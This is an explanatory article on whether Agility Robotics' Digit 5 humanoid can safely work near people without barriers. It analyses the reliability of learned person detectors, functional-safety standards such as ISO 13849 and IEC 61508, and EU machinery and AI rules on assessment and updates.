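On 15 September 2026 Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without barriers. Almost everything public about its safety comes from Agility and its partners. Customers can't yet check these claims, because early access begins in the first half of 2027 and general availability is due by the end of that year, according to techAU.

After an external controller caused earlier models to fall, Agility Robotics put a dedicated safety computer on the robot itself. It also added a Category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting power to the motors. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer provides functions at performance level d. Agility still considered this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept the robots behind barriers.

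Digit 5 is supposed to replace those barriers by using sensors and AI software to detect people nearby. It can then go around them, stop or sit down. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, instead mentions a "software-based safety control mechanism". Both descriptions can be right, since a safety controller runs software, but they don't establish how much hardware the controller shares with the AI software.

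The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Agility would build NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos Core software into the detection system. The two companies plan to have Digit's safety software and AI components inspected against standards including ISO 13849, but an outside body has yet to give final certification.

NVIDIA also offers software that uses cameras mounted in the building to control robots. These cameras could detect the worker behind the shelf before she steps out. But NVIDIA's product page uses Digit as its example of a robot protected by onboard sensors, so Digit 5 may not come with protection from building cameras. If a future version relies on them, it will have to handle a lost connection better than the early Digit did.

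Agility has sensibly moved the safety controller onto the robot, added a controlled way to stop and given the robot the option of sitting down. But the controller can respond to a person only after the AI software has detected one.

### Has the verification problem only moved?

A robot that recognises people with a learned program still depends on software nobody can fully verify. Suppose people come close enough to require a response ten times an hour, and the robot relies entirely on its safety controller to respond. To stay within the limit for performance level d, the controller may miss at most one person in 10 million. If the learned detector misses one in 10,000, the robot fails to respond once every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times too often. A better processor or brake circuit would barely change that failure rate.

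Such a detector would be very hard to test. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than one person in 10 million takes 30 million encounters without a miss. Staging them at five minutes each would take 2.5 million hours. Counting camera images instead of people wouldn't help, because successive images of the same person aren't independent tests.

Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. A system that checks ten times a second and wrongly reports a person once in 10,000 checks would interrupt the robot about 3.6 times an hour. Programmers could require two detections in a row, but in the extra tenth of a second, a robot and a worker approaching each other would get 26 centimetres closer. False alarms also tempt people to switch the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS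 would make pilots turn it off.

The makers of some robots can avoid learned detection. A wheeled base can stop for anything that enters a zone in front of it, person or pallet, so its scanner only has to measure distance. A robot that picks up boxes can't stop for every nearby object because it has to reach towards some of them, and telling a person from a box matters most for robots like this.

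Even so, a separate detector reduces how much has to be verified. It only has to detect whether someone is nearby, while the main controller also has to plan routes, grip boxes and follow instructions. The maker can leave the detector unchanged while updating everything else, so evidence about its reliability can accumulate. Agility Robotics says makers should measure how well such models perform, detect their failures and keep monitoring them in service. That is the right approach, but the company has not published an error rate for Digit 5's detector.

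The detector also doesn't have to be nearly perfect if the main controller is good. Suppose the main controller responds correctly to all but one person in 1,000. With ten encounters an hour, the robot then needs its safety controller only once every 100 hours. If the detector misses one of those people in 10,000, the combined failure rate is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ an hour,

which is at the limit for level d. By the rule of three, about 3,000 successful encounters would support the figure for the main controller and 30,000 the figure for the detector. A company could stage that many.

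This works only if the detector spots the people the main controller misses as reliably as it spots everyone else. Those people may be crouching, half hidden behind a pallet or standing in poor light, and another camera-based detector is likely to have trouble with them too. If the detector misses 2 per cent of them, the rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, two hundred times the limit. Agility or any other maker would therefore need to test the detector on the cases its main controller gets wrong, and preferably use a different kind of sensor, such as one that detects body heat.

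## What do standards and laws let software do on its own?

Agility Robotics and NVIDIA plan to have the safety software of the Digit humanoid inspected against published standards. For most of what a robot does, such standards don't require fences or mechanical stops. Standards and laws let software protect people, but they set conditions that software can seldom meet without hardware support.

### Design it out, guard against it, warn about it

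ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, ranks protections in order of preference. Designers first remove or reduce hazards through the design itself, then add guards or protective devices against those that remain, and finally warn people about any remaining risk. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) sets the same order in law. A manufacturer therefore can't use a warning sign in place of a guard it could have fitted.

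Software can help at every step, as the warehouse robot shows.

| Step | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Design the hazard out | Fit a lighter arm with rounded edges | Keep the wheels still until the arm has folded |
| Guard against what remains | Put up a fence with an interlocked gate | Detect a person and stop |
| Warn about the rest | Mark the floor and train the staff | Signal the robot's next turn with a light |

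Designing a hazard out is best because the protection then doesn't depend on anything working. A motor too weak to break a jaw is still too weak after the program crashes, while a strong motor that software holds to a low force is safe only as long as the software works. The law therefore treats even the rule about folding the arm as a safety function, and its maker has to show that it is reliable enough.

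### When can a program replace a fence?

The Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers choose a fixed guard, an interlocked gate, a protective device or a combination for the moving parts that do a machine's work, such as a robot's gripper. A protective device is anything that reduces the risk without being a physical barrier, so a scanner and a program that stops the robot can qualify.

The device must keep moving parts from starting while the operator is within reach, keep people from reaching those parts while they move, and stop the parts or keep them from starting if any one component fails. A program that runs alone on the robot's main computer will have trouble meeting the last requirement, because it freezes when the computer does. A hardware relay that cuts the power when the computer stops sending a signal would solve that problem.

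The law also makes some hardware compulsory. Gears, belts and other parts that transmit motion need a fixed or interlocked guard. Most machines need an emergency stop device, which must back up other protections, not replace them. Every machine needs a way to isolate it from its energy sources, with a lock if reconnection could endanger someone.

A loss of power must not create a hazardous situation. A low wheeled base can meet this requirement with brakes that engage when the power fails, but no software update can make a humanoid meet it if the robot falls over without power.

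### How do the standards deal with software?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849, the one for machine controls, allow safety functions to use software. So does ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which specifies what the safety functions of industrial robots must achieve. For example, a program might limit the warehouse robot's speed near people.

For software, the standards mostly regulate how engineers develop it and record later changes. This is a reasonable way to prevent mistakes, but it produces evidence of careful work rather than a measured error rate.

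The standards also cover the hardware that runs the program. At performance level d, designers usually give a safety function two channels that check each other. Each might calculate the robot's speed from its own sensors, and either could cut the power if the results differed. The same components can reach a higher level if these checks catch more faults.

Keeping safety software independent of other software matters most for a robot with a learned controller. Under IEC 61508, engineers have to treat all the software in a system as safety software unless they can show that the other software can't interfere with the part that protects people. So if the maker adds a short speed-limiting program to the main computer, the huge learned controller running there may have to meet the same requirements, and nobody knows how to make it meet them. Moving the short program to its own processor is often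 the easiest way to avoid this problem.

Humanoid developers are taking this approach too. Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025) describes SPARK, a research toolkit for robot safety, and work on running such a framework on a controller separate from the robot's operating system. The columnist, controls engineer Tobey Strauch, compares the separate controller to the safety controllers that already monitor factory machines.

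However, a completely separate safety controller has little information about the robot's task, so it will stop the robot unnecessarily. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. NVIDIA's software lets them run together. This could make a robot more useful, but a fault in one can affect the other through any message they exchange, so an assessor has to examine those messages as well.

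### What remains unsettled for learned software and humanoids?

These methods work best when an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A network trained to detect people has no specific line of code for detecting someone who is crouching, so a reviewer cannot check that requirement by reading the code.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, and the second with additional measures, but not the third. The report only provides information, so makers can't pass or fail it. A planned companion, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, although a technical specification ranks below a full international standard. Without agreed requirements, two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same detector.

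Humanoids add the problem of falling. According to Mint, an ISO panel studying what happens when they lose stability expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. The standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that must balance actively. In November 2025, Control Design wrote that no functional-safety certification existed for a humanoid. Agility plans to make its humanoid Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so customers may have the robot months before there is an agreed way to assess its falls.

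Such a robot can be legal in the EU even if no standard covers it. Compliance with standards is voluntary there, and a manufacturer may show in its technical file that another solution meets the law's requirements. This allows new designs, but the company that wants to sell the robot has to write the safety argument from scratch.

### Who checks the software before a robot goes on sale?

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of these are safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and machines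 with such a safety system built in.

The Machinery Regulation justifies this by noting that such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. When a learned safety system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. A large learned controller that plans routes and grips boxes needs no outside assessment on these grounds if something else performs the safety functions. This gives manufacturers a good reason to protect people with a simple scanner where they can, instead of the learned controller.

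It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers the networks in many robots, which developers train beforehand and leave unchanged until the next update. Software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions doesn't need the outside assessment. A manufacturer could argue that this exempts a fixed network for detecting people, because the network doesn't evolve while the robot works, even though it was produced by machine learning. Requiring the assessment fits the law's purpose better, because a fixed network is just as opaque as one that keeps learning and depends just as much on its training data.

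A robot that keeps learning must stay within its defined task and movement space, and its learning must not change any settings or rules in a dangerous way. Its software-based safety system must also record data about its safety decisions, and the law requires this data to be kept for a year. The log of safety-software versions must go back five years. These records would help investigators find out whether an update preceded an accident.

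### When does an update create a new machine?

An unplanned update that makes a robot more dangerous can be a "substantial modification" if the robot then needs certain new protections. Whoever makes such a change has to assess the robot again before putting it into service, much as if it were new. If a warehouse owner hires a software company that has never built a robot to make the change, that company takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

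The Machinery Regulation does not count changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned as substantial modifications. The manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the updates it foresees when it sells the robot. This works for an update with a known effect, such as a lower top speed, but works poorly for a retrained network, because a company can plan the retraining without being able to predict how the new version will behave. Waymo's August 2025 release was an ordinary planned update, but it caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

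Even an unplanned change is substantial only if it calls for measures to ensure stability or strength, or for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system. If retraining makes a robot worse at recognising crouching people, and more retraining would fix this, the change apparently doesn't qualify. The definition therefore covers updates that call for new equipment better than updates that only make the robot's judgement worse. National authorities can still act against a dangerous machine, but only once they learn about it.

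### What changed in 2026?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to impose requirements on AI that performs safety functions in machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this so that those requirements won't apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on relevant standards written for the AI Act.

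Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls this a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a man stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record exists that would let her or a safety representative find out why the system failed.

The concern is fair, but removing machinery from the AI Act isn't the main cause of the delay. The same amendment postponed the Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were late, so the forklift would have had to wait anyway. Social Europe also goes too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation requires outside assessment and records for self-evolving safety systems, but these rules may not cover a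 fixed braking network, and under them the records go to national authorities, not to the driver.

### Approval beforehand or correction afterwards?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover cars, which need approval under a separate EU law before they go on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the design before sale. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect afterwards and order a recall. States can add their own controls, such as permits for driverless cars.

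The best reason for checking beforehand is that a recall doesn't help the first person a machine injures. Correcting a fault afterwards also depends on someone noticing a pattern. Suppose a robot's stop function fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, ten times the limit for level d. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would have about 88 such failures a year, which anyone counting would soon notice. A small manufacturer with 20 robots in service would have fewer than two a year, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Most of these failures would injure nobody, and without a duty to report them, a regulator might never hear of any.

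An assessor can check a system beforehand only if there is a standard to check it against. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The late standards support part of her complaint, because a company can't comply efficiently with requirements that nobody has yet made precise. And if Waymo had been required to prove its cars safe first, it couldn't have collected the driverless miles that are now the best evidence of their safety.

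Approval can delay repairs as well. If an assessor took two months to approve a correction to the faulty stop function, the fleet of 1,000 robots would have about 15 more dangerous failures during the wait. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting manufacturers immediately install changes that only slow a robot down or shrink its operating domain, while still requiring assessment before changes that let it do more. They would still need to check the restrictions afterwards, since a robot that stops more often may stop in front of a fire exit.
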